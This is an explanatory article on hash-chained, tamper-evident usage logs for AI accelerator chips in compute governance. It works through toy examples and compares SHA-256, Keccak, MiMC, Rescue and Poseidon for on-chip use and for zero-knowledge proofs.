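# Hash functions for chained AI chip usage logs: Poseidon, Rescue and MiMC compared with SHA-256 and Keccak

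## What a hash-chained usage log is and what must be proved about it

A hash-chained usage log is a running record of a chip's work in which every entry contains a digest of the entries before it, so that a later change to any of them can be detected. The chips are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, which do most of the arithmetic when a company trains or runs an AI model. A digest is the short, fixed-length output that a hash function produces from an input of any length. Designers can use older hash functions such as SHA-256 and Keccak (the basis of the SHA-3 standard), which shuffle bits and machine words and which cryptographers have spent well over a decade trying to break. They can also use newer ones such as MiMC, Rescue and Poseidon, which add and multiply numbers because their inventors wanted hashes that need little computation inside a certain kind of mathematical proof.

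Interest in such logs comes from laws and proposed treaties whose rules depend on how much computation a developer uses. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the rules in the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. A log on the chip could provide that check. However, the chip's owner has good reason not to hand the log over, since it would show when the company trained its models, at what scale and with what pauses. The owner would rather prove the total amount of computation and reveal nothing else, which makes the choice of hash difficult.

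### The log and its chain

Accelerators already contain performance counters, which measure activity such as memory accesses, floating-point operations and data moved between chips. At a fixed interval, the chip copies the counter values into a record, along with a sequence number and the time. It then hashes the record with the previous digest. If rᵢ is the i-th record and H the hash function, the new digest is dᵢ = H(rᵢ, dᵢ₋₁), where d₀ is a fixed starting value. The chip signs the latest digest with a private key that never leaves the chip, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check the signature. The owner can keep the records on ordinary disks, since only the key, the latest digest and the live counters need protection inside the chip.

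In a toy version, each record is a single number, the count of operations done in that interval. The hash is deliberately weak: it adds the record to the previous digest, cubes the sum, and keeps the remainder after division by 101. The starting value is 0. A chip that logs 12, 30 and 7 gets the digests 11, 39 and 73, and signs 73. An owner who wants to under-report the chip's use might then edit or delete the second record.

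| History shown to the verifier | Records | Digests |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 12, 30, 7 | 11, 39, 73 |
| Second record edited | 12, 10, 7 | 11, 70, 13 |
| Second record deleted | 12, 7 | 11, 75 |

The verifier recomputes the chain from the records and compares the last digest with the one the chip signed. Neither 13 nor 75 matches the signed digest, 73, and the owner cannot sign a new digest without the chip's key.

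With a hash this weak, though, a more careful owner can falsify the log undetected. The records 12, 4 and 4 give the digests 11, 42 and 73, which end in the signed value even though the total falls from 49 to 20. The final digests match because the last step of the honest chain hashes 7 and 39, the last step of the false one hashes 4 and 42, and both pairs add up to 46. Two different inputs with the same digest form a collision, and a hash function is collision resistant if nobody can find one with any realistic amount of computing. Collision resistance stops an owner from swapping a true record for a false one, because two different histories that end in the same digest must contain a collision. Either their last inputs differ, which is a collision, or their last inputs agree, in which case the previous digests agree too and the same argument applies one step earlier. Sequence numbers extend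 this argument to histories of different lengths by ensuring that their last records are never identical.

Owners also choose what their chips run, so an owner could search in advance for two records with the same digest, run the job that produces the first, and show the verifier the second. The log therefore needs full collision resistance, not just the weaker assurance that nobody can find another record that matches a digest the chip has already produced.

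Preimage resistance is the separate requirement that nobody, given only a digest, can find an input that produces it. It stops an owner who has destroyed the true records from inventing a history that fits the signed digest. It also stops a verifier from working backwards from the digest to the private records. The toy hash lacks this property, since raising 73 to the 67th power modulo 101 gives 46, and any record and previous digest that add up to 46 will produce 73. Even with a preimage-resistant hash, if a usage counter has only a few million plausible values, a verifier can hash each of them and see which one fits, so a careful designer mixes a random secret number into every record.

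For a good hash with a 256-bit digest, brute force takes around 2¹²⁸ hash computations to find a collision and around 2²⁵⁶ to find a preimage, both far too many to be feasible.

### What the chain does not catch

A hash chain protects records after the chip has written them, but it does not show whether they were true when written. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about cryptographic modules in general, noting that correct processing does not make the output trustworthy if someone has corrupted the input. The paper notes that a user can directly control and reset today's performance counters, which exist for debugging, and calls for "secure meters" that the user cannot tamper with.

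An owner can also leave the chain intact and show only an old part of it. Suppose the chip signed one digest on Monday and another on Friday. The Monday digest still carries a valid signature, and a history that stops on Monday matches it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tamper-evident log of what an AI service discloses about its users, calls this a rollback. It distinguishes a rollback from a split view, in which the operator shows conflicting histories to different readers. The log's own structure exposes neither, so readers have to compare the histories they were shown, or independent witnesses or trusted code have to keep track of the latest state. On a chip, the natural remedy is for the verifier to demand a fresh signature over the current digest and a random number, backed by what O'Gara and colleagues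 describe as a monotonic counter, a component whose value only rises and survives a loss of power. Flash memory is slow to write and wears out, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the value at intervals, such as hourly, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for one last save when someone cuts the power.

The hardest omission to detect is a log that was never kept. An owner could report accurately on a thousand chips and leave out another thousand. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of treaty verification, addresses this by assuming that the verifier separately knows the owner's total computing capacity, for instance from the number of chips and a claim that they ran almost continuously. The verifier can detect a missing certificate only if it knows this total.

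Sensors outside the chip may help with both false counters and missing logs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clipped a current-measuring coil to a GPU's supply and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference (running a finished model). A statistical model fitted only to the permitted work (idling and inference) flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. If the operator secretly trains while the statistical model is being fitted, however, the monitor can later miss hidden training, so this cross-check on the log also depends on the operator being honest at the start.

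### Why the hash has to be computed twice

To check a single record in a chain, a verifier needs that record and everything after it. A Merkle tree is more convenient. The chip hashes each record, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest, the root, remains. The root commits to every record, as the end of a chain does, but the owner can prove that one record belongs to the log by showing only the neighbouring digest at each level, which means 20 digests for a million records. A log can also use both, with a chain running as records arrive and a tree over each day or month.

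Both structures still require the owner to show records. A zero-knowledge proof removes that requirement. It is a short piece of data that a prover uses to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be roughly, "I know a list of records that hashes to this signed digest, and their counters add up to no more than X." The digest and X are public, and the records stay with the owner. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, want chips to support claims of this form, such as that a model took less than some total of FLOP to train, without disclosing the exact figure.

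Proving the first half of the statement, that the records hash to the digest, takes more computation than proving the second. The proof has to cover every step of every hash computation, and those steps must be translated from the form a chip runs into one the proof system can use. Most proof systems work in a prime field, the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with addition and multiplication that wrap around at p. The toy hash uses p = 101, while real systems use primes from about 31 to more than 250 bits long. The prover restates the computation as a list of constraints, each an equation that usually contains one multiplication. A proof with more constraints generally takes longer to make.

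The toy hash cubes s, the sum of the record and the previous digest. This takes two constraints, u = s × s and d = u × s, so three records need six. Adding up the total takes almost no extra work in many proof systems. The prover must also show that each counter is in its proper range, because arithmetic in the field wraps at 101, so a record of 81 would act as −20 and shrink the total.

SHA-256 fits this format badly because much of its work consists of XOR, which compares two bits and returns 1 if they differ. A prime field has no such operation, so the prover must represent each bit as a separate field element and add the constraint b × b = b to force it to be 0 or 1. The XOR of bits a and b then becomes a + b − 2ab, which takes one multiplication. An XOR of two 32-bit words thus takes 32 constraints, compared with 32 tiny gates on a chip. Poseidon and its relatives instead rely on multiplication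 in a large prime field, which takes the prover a single constraint but requires a substantial block of circuitry on a chip.

So the same hash has to run both on the chip, when it writes the record, and inside the proof. A hash that takes little computation in one place may take a lot in the other, and a 2026 proposal for verifying AI training uses both Poseidon and SHA-256. The proof does not make up for a weak hash. In the toy example, the owner does know three records that hash to 73 and add up to 20, and could give a valid proof of that.

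Some designs avoid the second computation by trusting hardware to open the records and report on them. In Petrie and colleagues' scheme, a small auditable "guarantee processor", sealed in with the AI chip, checks the claim and signs the result. This needs far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but everyone must trust the processor and its software. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that rival states ever would. In his design for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, monitors sit on network cables, the verifier receives only signed hashes, and a random sample of the underlying data is opened in an air-gapped room inside the owner's facility. Zero-knowledge proofs are a fallback, to be used if they mature. He also expects totals of training FLOP alone to be too coarse to expose a covert programme, which is an objection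 to the usefulness of the whole exercise as well as to its cryptography.

### How far on-chip logging has come

Several proposals include parts of a hash-chained log. O'Gara and colleagues describe what they call compute accounting, in which a chip meters its own activity, ideally inside a protected execution environment, and signs the measurements with a key unique to the device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sizes a FLOP log for a large cluster. Each contributing accelerator needs 16 bytes for an identifier and 12 for its count, and each batch of unexplained outside data needs a 32-byte hash, so a million sources take up roughly 30 megabytes. This log keeps only the latest counts, which accelerators pass along with their data so that no operation is counted twice. But Petrie and Aarne also want the guarantee processor to hold months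 of logs in memory that is only partly trusted, with a secure memory to detect any change. A hash chain is one way to do this, with the records in the partly trusted memory and the latest digest in the secure one.

None of this is close to production. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and put on-chip metering under "requires R&D", the category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He describes three ways to build it: thousands of small security blocks spread over the chip, a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure, or an adaptation of the existing performance counters. The last is the cheapest and, in his judgement, the weakest against a determined adversary. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take a further 4 years for enough of the new chips to be in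 use.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) found that even high-end chips now in data centres, such as the H100, offer no sealed logging. A privileged host (administrator-level software on the GPU's server) can reset, forge or suppress the counters. They consider protected execution environments unreliable because researchers have often broken them, and instead try to infer usage from how quickly a GPU solves set puzzles.

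Commercial monitoring has nonetheless begun to take on a regulatory role. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November that Nvidia will require cloud providers outside the US that specialise in AI hardware to use its Fleet Intelligence tool against smuggling and diversion. According to Nvidia, the tool uses a software agent on the host to stream readings to a cloud service, alongside a cryptographic check of the GPU's integrity. When Nvidia previewed the service, it called it optional and said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. An agent on the host is a reasonable way to find missing chips, but its usage figures could be forged because it runs where Monfared and colleagues locate the forger.

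A designer has to choose a hash years before anyone relies on the log, and circuitry is hard to change once the chips have shipped. The choice depends on how many hash calls the log will need, how much computation it takes to prove each call, how well the function has withstood attack, and how much silicon it takes up. The number of calls depends partly on how the designer packs and pads the records.

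## How SHA-256, Keccak, MiMC, Rescue and Poseidon work

All five hashes scramble their input by repeating a simple round many times. A round mixes the data, usually adds a constant so that no two rounds are identical, and applies at least one nonlinear step. Without that step, every part of the digest would be a plain sum of parts of the input, and anyone could find collisions and preimages by solving linear equations. For bits, XOR is linear and AND is not. In a prime field, adding two elements or multiplying one by a known constant is linear, but multiplying two unknown elements is not. SHA-256 and Keccak therefore use AND as a nonlinear operation, and SHA-256 also relies on the carries in ordinary addition. MiMC, Rescue and Poseidon instead raise field elements to a power. Cryptographers call such a nonlinear step an S-box, short for substitution box.

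The rounds handle only a fixed amount of data, so each hash needs a mode, which is a rule for feeding in a message of any length. SHA-256 chains calls to a compression function, which turns a long input into a shorter output. Keccak, Rescue and Poseidon use a newer mode called the sponge. MiMC began as a cipher, and implementers have used both modes to turn it into a hash.

### SHA-256

The US National Security Agency published SHA-256 in 2001. The current specification is the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which reissued it in 2015 without changing the algorithm.

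SHA-256 processes a message in 512-bit blocks. It first pads the message to a multiple of 512 bits by adding a 1 bit, then as many 0 bits as needed, then the message's original length as a 64-bit number. For the 24-bit message "abc", the padding is a 1, 423 zeros and the number 24 written in 64 bits.

SHA-256 carries a 256-bit chaining value from one block to the next, stored as eight 32-bit words. The starting value comes from the square roots of the first eight primes, and the 64 constants used later come from the cube roots of the first 64 primes. Designers often take constants from familiar sources like these to show that they did not choose them to hide a weakness.

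For each block, the algorithm first prepares a message schedule of 64 words, W₀ to W₆₃. The first 16 are the block itself. Each later word is a sum of four earlier ones:

Wₜ = σ₁(Wₜ₋₂) + Wₜ₋₇ + σ₀(Wₜ₋₁₅) + Wₜ₋₁₆

All additions wrap around at 2³². The functions σ₀ and σ₁ each make three copies of a word, move the bits of each copy by a different distance, and XOR the copies together. They rotate two of the copies, so bits that leave one end return at the other, and shift the third, so bits that leave the end are lost. One changed bit in the block therefore spreads to many words of the schedule.

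The algorithm then copies the chaining value into eight working words, a to h, and runs 64 steps. Step t computes two temporary words:

T₁ = h + Σ₁(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + Kₜ + Wₜ

T₂ = Σ₀(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

Here Kₜ is the constant for the step, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ each XOR three rotated copies of a word. Ch (for "choose") and Maj work bit by bit. Ch takes the bit from f where e has a 1 and from g where e has a 0. Maj takes the value that at least two of its three inputs share. Every word then moves one place along, from a to b, b to c and so on. The new a is T₁ + T₂, and the new e is the old d plus T₁. Each step computes new values for only two of the eight words, which is why the algorithm needs so many steps.

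After step 64, the algorithm adds the working words to the chaining value it started from, and the result becomes the chaining value for the next block. Anyone who knows the block can reverse each of the 64 steps, so without this addition an attacker could choose a block, run the steps backwards from a target digest, and obtain a chaining value that leads to it. The addition means the attacker would need to know the starting chaining value before running the steps backwards.

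The chaining value after the last block is the digest. SHA-256 is thus itself a small hash chain, with blocks in place of records. The message length in the padding serves the same purpose as the sequence numbers in the log, since it ensures that messages of different lengths have different last blocks.

### Keccak and the sponge

Guido Bertoni, Joan Daemen, Michaël Peeters and Gilles Van Assche designed Keccak for a public competition that NIST opened in 2007. NIST announced it as the winner on 2 October 2012, according to its *SHA-3 Standardization*. NIST's *SHA-3 Standard* (2015) specifies the Keccak-based functions and presents them as a supplement to SHA-256 and its relatives. The two families use different design principles, so a breakthrough in attacking one would not necessarily weaken the other.

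Keccak is built on a permutation, a function that scrambles a fixed number of bits in a way that anyone can undo. The permutation acts on a state of 1,600 bits, arranged as a 5-by-5 grid of 64-bit words called lanes. A column is the five bits at the same position in five lanes along one direction of the grid, and a row is the five bits at the same position along the other. Each of the 24 rounds applies five steps, which NIST calls step mappings and names with Greek letters.

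- θ (theta) XORs each bit with the parities of two nearby columns. The parity of a column is 1 if it holds an odd number of 1s, so every new bit depends on 11 old ones.
- ρ (rho) rotates each lane by its own fixed distance.
- π (pi) moves the lanes to new places in the grid.
- χ (chi) changes each bit according to the next two bits in its row.
- ι (iota) XORs a constant, different in each round, into a single lane.

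Only χ is nonlinear. It flips a bit if the next bit in the row is 0 and the one after that is 1, with the row wrapping around. For example, the row 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The first bit flips because 0 and 1 follow it, and the fourth flips because it is followed by the 0 at the end and then the 1 at the start. χ takes one AND for each bit of the state, or 1,600 per round. The steps ρ and π take no logic on a chip, since they only determine which wire goes where.

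A permutation alone is not a hash function, because anyone can run it backwards. The sponge construction solves this by dividing the state into a rate, which the message is mixed into, and a capacity, which the message never directly changes. In SHA3-256, which produces a 256-bit digest, the rate is 1,088 bits and the capacity is 512 bits. The sponge hashes a message as follows.

1. Set all 1,600 bits to zero, pad the message and cut it into blocks of 1,088 bits.
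2. XOR the first block into the rate and apply the permutation. Repeat for each further block. This is the absorbing phase.
3. Read the digest from the rate. If the application needs more output than the rate holds, apply the permutation again and read more. This is the squeezing phase.

The size of the capacity limits a sponge's security. If an attacker finds two messages that leave the same value in the capacity, they can choose the next blocks to cancel any difference in the rate, which makes the two states identical. Finding such a pair takes about 2^(c/2) attempts for a capacity of c bits, as in any collision search. A sponge with an ideal permutation is secure up to about that number of calls to the permutation. For SHA3-256 this limit is 2²⁵⁶, but the 256-bit digest lowers the limit for collisions to 2¹²⁸.

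A sponge also hides part of its state (the capacity), whereas a SHA-256 digest is the entire chaining value. Someone who knows a SHA-256 digest and the message's length can therefore continue hashing from there to get the digest of a longer message, without seeing the original. SHA-3 resists this length extension because its digest reveals nothing about the capacity.

The name Keccak can refer to either SHA3-256 or the original Keccak-256, which give different digests for the same input. NIST's standard appends two bits to every message, and the competition version did not. Ethereum adopted the original before the standard was final. A log format has to specify which one it uses, or an honest owner's records will fail the check when the verifier uses the other.

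### MiMC

MiMC is the simplest of the algebraic hashes. In *MiMC*, Albrecht, Grassi and colleagues (2016) set out to design a cipher and a hash with as few multiplications as possible, for use in zero-knowledge proofs and related techniques. They revived the idea behind a 1995 cipher by Kaisa Nyberg and Lars Knudsen, which used six rounds built around the cube function x³. Two years later Thomas Jakobsen and Knudsen published efficient attacks on that cipher, and a standard textbook described such constructions as "not serious, for various reasons". Albrecht and colleagues concluded that the cube function would be safe with around a hundred rounds instead of six.

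A cipher turns a block of data x into a scrambled block with the help of a key k. In MiMC both are single field elements. Round i adds the key and a constant cᵢ, then raises the sum to a power:

x → (x + k + cᵢ)ᵈ

The constant is zero in the first round and an arbitrary fixed number in every later round. After the last round, the cipher adds the key once more.

Raising to the power d must be invertible, meaning that no two field elements have the same d-th power. In the field of integers modulo p, this holds exactly when d and p − 1 have no common factor greater than 1. With the toy prime p = 101, for example, d can be 3 because 3 does not divide 100, but it cannot be 5. The fifth powers of 1 and 95 are both 1, so a round with that exponent would lose information.

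The number of rounds follows from the degree of the polynomial that describes the cipher. With d = 3, one round is a cubic polynomial in x, two rounds give degree 9, and r rounds give degree 3ʳ. An attacker who collects slightly more input-output pairs than the degree can reconstruct the whole polynomial, just as two points determine a straight line. This interpolation attack broke the cipher of 1995. Albrecht and colleagues therefore use enough rounds for the degree to reach the field size p, so that reconstruction takes as much work as trying every input. That requires log p / log d rounds, rounded up.

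Many applications on Ethereum use the elliptic curve BN254, whose proof systems work modulo a 254-bit prime p. Cubing is not invertible modulo p, but raising to the fifth or seventh power is. In *EdDSA For Baby Jubjub Elliptic Curve with MiMC-7 Hash*, Baylina and Bellés specify seventh powers and 91 rounds, because 91 is the smallest n for which 7ⁿ exceeds p. They call 7 the optimal exponent, although fifth powers would take slightly fewer multiplications, with 110 rounds of three instead of 91 rounds of four.

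A Go implementation by arnaucube sets the first of the 91 constants to zero and derives the others by repeatedly applying Keccak-256 to a fixed seed, so even this algebraic hash depends on a standard one during setup.

What remains is to turn the cipher into a hash. A cipher is reversible for anyone who knows the key, and a hash has no secret key. EthSnarks' *MiMC and Miyaguchi–Preneel OWF*, the documentation of an Ethereum software library, describes one solution, which takes its name from two cryptographers. The previous output hᵢ₋₁ becomes the key for the next piece of message mᵢ, and the mode adds both of them to the result:

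hᵢ = E(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ) + hᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ

Here E(k, x) is the cipher with key k applied to x. The extra additions serve the same purpose as the one at the end of a SHA-256 block. To run the cipher backwards from hᵢ, an attacker must first subtract mᵢ, which is the value they are trying to find.

This mode suits a usage log if each record fits into a single field element, since hᵢ₋₁ can be the previous digest and mᵢ the new record. For longer inputs, EthSnarks recommends different round constants for each piece of the message and a different starting value for each purpose, such as each level of a Merkle tree.

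The toy hash in the earlier log example was a single MiMC round with d = 3 and no constant, which is why the pair 7 and 39 collided with the pair 4 and 42. Adding a second round, with 5 as its constant, gives the two pairs different hashes. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

| Step | Record 7, previous digest 39 | Record 4, previous digest 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: add the key | 7 + 39 = 46 | 4 + 42 = 46 |
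| Round 1: cube | 73 | 73 |
| Round 2: add the key and 5 | 73 + 39 + 5 = 16 | 73 + 42 + 5 = 19 |
| Round 2: cube | 56 | 92 |
| Add the key once more | 95 | 33 |
| Add the record and the previous digest | 40 | 79 |

After the first round, both columns hold 73. The second round uses the key again, and because the keys differ, so do the results. The simple shortcut for finding collisions therefore no longer works, though with only 101 possible digests, they are still easy to find by trial and error.

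Albrecht and colleagues proposed a sponge for MiMC. A single 254-bit element is too small to hold both a rate and a capacity, so their main version uses a 1,025-bit field. EthSnarks gives this as one reason for choosing the Miyaguchi–Preneel mode, which needs no change of field.

Another way to make room is to use two elements in a Feistel network. Each round adds the key and a constant to the left element, raises the sum to a power, adds the result to the right element, and swaps the two. The designers require twice as many rounds for this version. The Ethereum Foundation's *MiMC Hash Challenge Bounty* gives the usual parameters for BN254 as 220 rounds with fifth powers, one element of rate and one of capacity. Developers call this version MiMCSponge. A system described as using "MiMC" could therefore be using either of two functions, which produce unrelated digests.

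### Rescue and Rescue-Prime

Tomer Ashur and Siemen Dhooghe designed a cipher called Jarvis and a hash function called Friday for zero-knowledge proofs, but other cryptographers broke both soon after publication. In 2019, Ashur and Dhooghe responded by designing Vision for binary fields and Rescue for prime fields with Abdelrahaman Aly, Eli Ben-Sasson and Alan Szepieniec.

Rescue's state consists of several field elements, commonly three, and every round has two halves. The first half replaces each element with its d-th root, mixes the elements with a matrix, and adds constants. The second half does the same with d-th powers instead of roots. Over BN254, d is 5. Rescue uses a sponge like Keccak's, but combines the message with the state by field addition instead of XOR.

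Rescue and Poseidon both multiply the state by a matrix, which replaces each element with a weighted sum of all of them. They use an MDS ("maximum distance separable") matrix, which mixes as thoroughly as any linear step can. If two states with t elements differ in one place before the multiplication, they differ in all t places afterwards. More generally, for any two different states, the number of differing places before and after adds up to at least t + 1. A matrix is MDS exactly when every square submatrix is invertible. The S-boxes make each element depend on the input in a complicated way, and the matrix spreads that complexity to the other elements.

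The d-th root explains both Rescue's strength and its main drawback. In a field of prime size p, with a suitable d, every element has exactly one d-th root. Raising the element to a power e gives this root if d × e leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p − 1. For cubes modulo 101, e is 67, since 3 × 67 = 201, which is why the 67th power reversed the toy hash. Even with the usual shortcut of repeated squaring, getting from 73 back to 46 takes eight multiplications. Checking the answer takes two modulo 101: 46 × 46 = 96 and 96 × 46 = 73.

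The gap between computing a fifth root and checking it widens as the field grows. Over BN254, e is about 250 bits long, so computing the root takes about 250 squarings and many other multiplications, while checking it still takes three multiplications. A zero-knowledge proof needs only the check. The prover computes the root y outside the proof, supplies it as a hidden value, and proves that y⁵ = x. Since each x has only one fifth root, the prover cannot substitute a different y.

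A chip that writes a log has no such shortcut, because it must compute the root before anyone can check it. *Poseidon* (Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2021) cites third-party measurements on an ordinary processor. With three elements, one Rescue permutation took 0.525 milliseconds, about 16 times as long as one Poseidon permutation, which took 0.033 milliseconds.

In return, the degree grows quickly. Written as an ordinary polynomial, the fifth root has a degree close to the size of the field, so the interpolation attack that determines MiMC's round count fails after very few rounds. Running the permutation backwards does not help the attacker, because the powers then become roots. However, an attacker can write down the same simple equations that the prover uses, y⁵ = x for each root, and try to solve them together. This attack determines the number of rounds in Rescue, which is 16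 with three elements.

Szepieniec, Ashur and Dhooghe published a revised specification, Rescue-Prime, in 2020. It reverses the two halves of each round, so that the round starts with powers and ends with roots, and derives the constants from SHAKE-256, a relative of SHA3-256. It also reduces the safety margin. The original design doubled the number of rounds that seemed necessary against known attacks, while Rescue-Prime increases it by half. For three elements over BN254 with fifth powers, this gives 14 rounds.

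### Poseidon

Lorenzo Grassi, Dmitry Khovratovich, Christian Rechberger, Arnab Roy and Markus Schofnegger began work on Poseidon in autumn 2018, released a first version in 2019 and published it at a major security conference in 2021. Three of the five had also worked on MiMC, and the team cites its simple power function as an inspiration. The team also designed a related hash for binary fields, Starkad, but dropped it after finding it less secure and not especially useful.

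Poseidon keeps several elements in its state, as Rescue does, but uses no roots. Every round has three steps:

1. Add a constant to each element.
2. Apply the S-box, which raises an element to the power d.
3. Multiply the state by an MDS matrix.

Poseidon saves work by leaving out most of the S-boxes. A full round applies the S-box to every element of the state, while a partial round applies it to only one. In the common version for BN254 and similar fields, the state has three elements, d is 5, and the permutation runs four full rounds, 57 partial rounds, and four more full rounds. That makes 8 × 3 + 57 = 81 S-boxes, compared with 195 if all 65 rounds were full.

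The two kinds of round defend against different attacks. Statistical attacks track how a small difference between two inputs spreads through the rounds, and they work best when that difference passes through few S-boxes. Full rounds at both ends block them. Algebraic attacks treat the hash as a system of polynomial equations and try to solve it. Resistance to them depends mainly on the degree of the polynomials, which a single S-box multiplies by five, provided the matrix then passes the result to the other elements. Grassi and colleagues caution that one cannot replace t partial rounds with one full round that has the same number of S-boxes. The full round would multiply the degree by five only once, whereas the partial rounds do so t times.

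A single round over the toy field is short enough to work through by hand. Raising to the fifth power is not invertible modulo 101, so this version uses cubes. The state starts as 0 (the capacity), 7 (the record) and 39 (the previous digest). The constants are 2, 3 and 4, and the matrix has the rows (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Multiplying the state by this matrix adds the sum of all three elements to each element.

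| Step | Full round | Partial round |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 7, 39 | 0, 7, 39 |
| Add the constants | 2, 10, 43 | 2, 10, 43 |
| Cube | 8, 91, 20 | 8, 10, 43 |
| Multiply by the matrix | 26, 8, 38 | 69, 71, 3 |

In the full round, 8, 91 and 20 sum to 119, which is 18 modulo 101. Adding 18 to each element gives 26, 8 (109 modulo 101) and 38. If the record had been 8 instead of 7, the full round would have produced 54, 64 and 66, so changing one element changes all three outputs.

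In the longer version of the paper, Grassi and colleagues use Cauchy matrices as the real matrices, because these are always MDS. To make one, the designer picks distinct numbers x₁ to xₜ and y₁ to yₜ and sets the entry in row i and column j to 1 / (xᵢ + yⱼ), dividing in the field.

An MDS matrix can still have a weakness. A partial round applies the S-box to only one element, so an attacker can look for pairs of inputs whose difference never reaches that element. Such differences always exist for up to t − 1 rounds, but with some of the matrices that the first version allowed, they could last through all the partial rounds. The designers now generate matrices at random and discard any that fail a test for this defect.

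Poseidon also uses a sponge to hash. With a three-element state, two elements form the rate and one the capacity, and the digest is one element. A capacity of about 254 bits gives roughly 128-bit security against collisions and preimages. One call can absorb a one-element record and the previous digest, or two digests in a Merkle tree.

The capacity can start at a nonzero value that marks what the hash is for. Grassi and colleagues suggest 3 for a Merkle tree that joins digests in pairs, and 2⁶⁴ for a message of variable length with a one-element digest. In a log that uses both a chain and a tree, this technique, called domain separation, prevents anyone from passing off a chain step as a tree step, or the reverse.

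Poseidon needs fewer rounds than MiMC partly because its designers, Grassi and colleagues, set a different target. MiMC adds rounds until its degree matches the size of the field, around 2²⁵⁴. Grassi and colleagues stop at the security level, 2¹²⁸, because an attack that takes more work than that does not violate their security claim. By their formula, an interpolation attack reaches at most 57 rounds of the three-element version. After considering all the attacks they knew of, they added a margin of two full rounds and 7.5% more partial rounds, which they describe as arbitrary.

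### Poseidon2 and smaller primes

In Poseidon, the matrix takes up much of the running time on an ordinary processor. A matrix for t elements has t² entries, so each round needs t² multiplications by constants. These are linear and add little or nothing to many kinds of proof, but a processor still has to do them. Grassi and colleagues rearranged the partial rounds so that each needs only about 2t multiplications. In a test with 24 elements of 64 bits, this made the permutation about five times faster.

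Poseidon2, published by Grassi, Khovratovich and Schofnegger in 2023, keeps the S-boxes and the arrangement of full and partial rounds but uses two new matrices. The matrix for partial rounds has a 1 everywhere except on the diagonal, so a processor can add up the state once, multiply each element by its own constant, and add the sum to each product. That takes t multiplications instead of t². The matrix for full rounds consists of small whole numbers, chosen so that multiplying the state by it takes only a few additions and doublings. For a state of three elements, it is the matrix in the worked example above.

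For larger states, the full-round matrix repeats a four-by-four MDS block and is no longer MDS as a whole. Poseidon2 also applies this matrix once before the first round, and in partial rounds it adds a constant only to the element that enters the S-box. The designers reported up to 90% fewer multiplications in the linear steps, but some later attacks exploit the simpler structure.

Poseidon2 can also work without the sponge when the input has a fixed length, as in a Merkle tree. In this compression mode, the two input digests fill the entire state, leaving no capacity. After the permutation, the mode adds the original input to the result and keeps only part of the sum as the new digest. The addition prevents anyone from running the permutation backwards, as it does in SHA-256 and the Miyaguchi–Preneel mode.

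The choice of prime depends on the proof system. Systems that rely on elliptic curves must work in their curve's field, which is why 254-bit primes are so common. Newer systems that rely only on hashes can use much smaller primes, so that each field element fits into one machine word. Three popular 31-bit primes are BabyBear (2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1), KoalaBear (2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1) and Mersenne31 (2³¹ − 1). Goldilocks (2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1) has 64 bits.

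A smaller prime changes the hash in several ways. First, the state needs more elements. A capacity of one 31-bit element would be insecure, because an attacker could find a collision in it after about 50,000 attempts. The capacity and the digest each need eight such elements, or four 64-bit elements. Typical states therefore have 16 or 24 elements over a 31-bit prime, and 8 or 12 over Goldilocks. Two digests fill a 16-element state over a 31-bit prime and leave no room for a capacity, so trees built with this state size use the compression mode.

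The exponent also changes, because it must share no factor with p − 1. The smallest usable exponent is 3 for KoalaBear, 5 for Mersenne31, and 7 for BabyBear and Goldilocks.

Small fields also need fewer partial rounds, since a polynomial over a 31-bit field reaches its maximum useful degree much sooner. By the same formula that gives 57 rounds for the 254-bit version, an interpolation attack reaches only 14 rounds of the version with 16 BabyBear elements. The usual Poseidon2 parameters for this version are 8 full and 13 partial rounds. KoalaBear has 20 partial rounds because its S-box uses cubes, which raise the degree more slowly. The BabyBear version has 141 S-boxes, compared with 81 in the 254-bit version. But each of its multiplications involves two 31-bit numbers, while a processor has to build the product of two 254-bit numbers from many smaller products.

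Poseidon is therefore a family of hash functions that can differ in prime, width, exponent, matrices and number of rounds. A log specification that names only the family leaves the digest undefined. The table lists the versions described here, with BN254 as the field for the 254-bit hashes.

| Hash | State | Rounds | Nonlinear step | Field or data type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 256-bit chaining value, 512-bit block | 64 steps | AND (in Ch and Maj) and carries in addition | Bits and 32-bit words |
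| SHA3-256 (Keccak) | 1,600 bits | 24 | AND (in χ) | Bits, in 64-bit lanes |
| MiMC-7 | 1 element, 254 bits | 91 | x⁷ | 254-bit prime |
| MiMCSponge | 2 elements, 508 bits | 220 | x⁵ on one element | 254-bit prime |
| Rescue | 3 elements, 762 bits | 16 | Fifth root, then x⁵, on all elements | 254-bit prime |
| Rescue-Prime | 3 elements, 762 bits | 14 | x⁵, then fifth root, on all elements | 254-bit prime |
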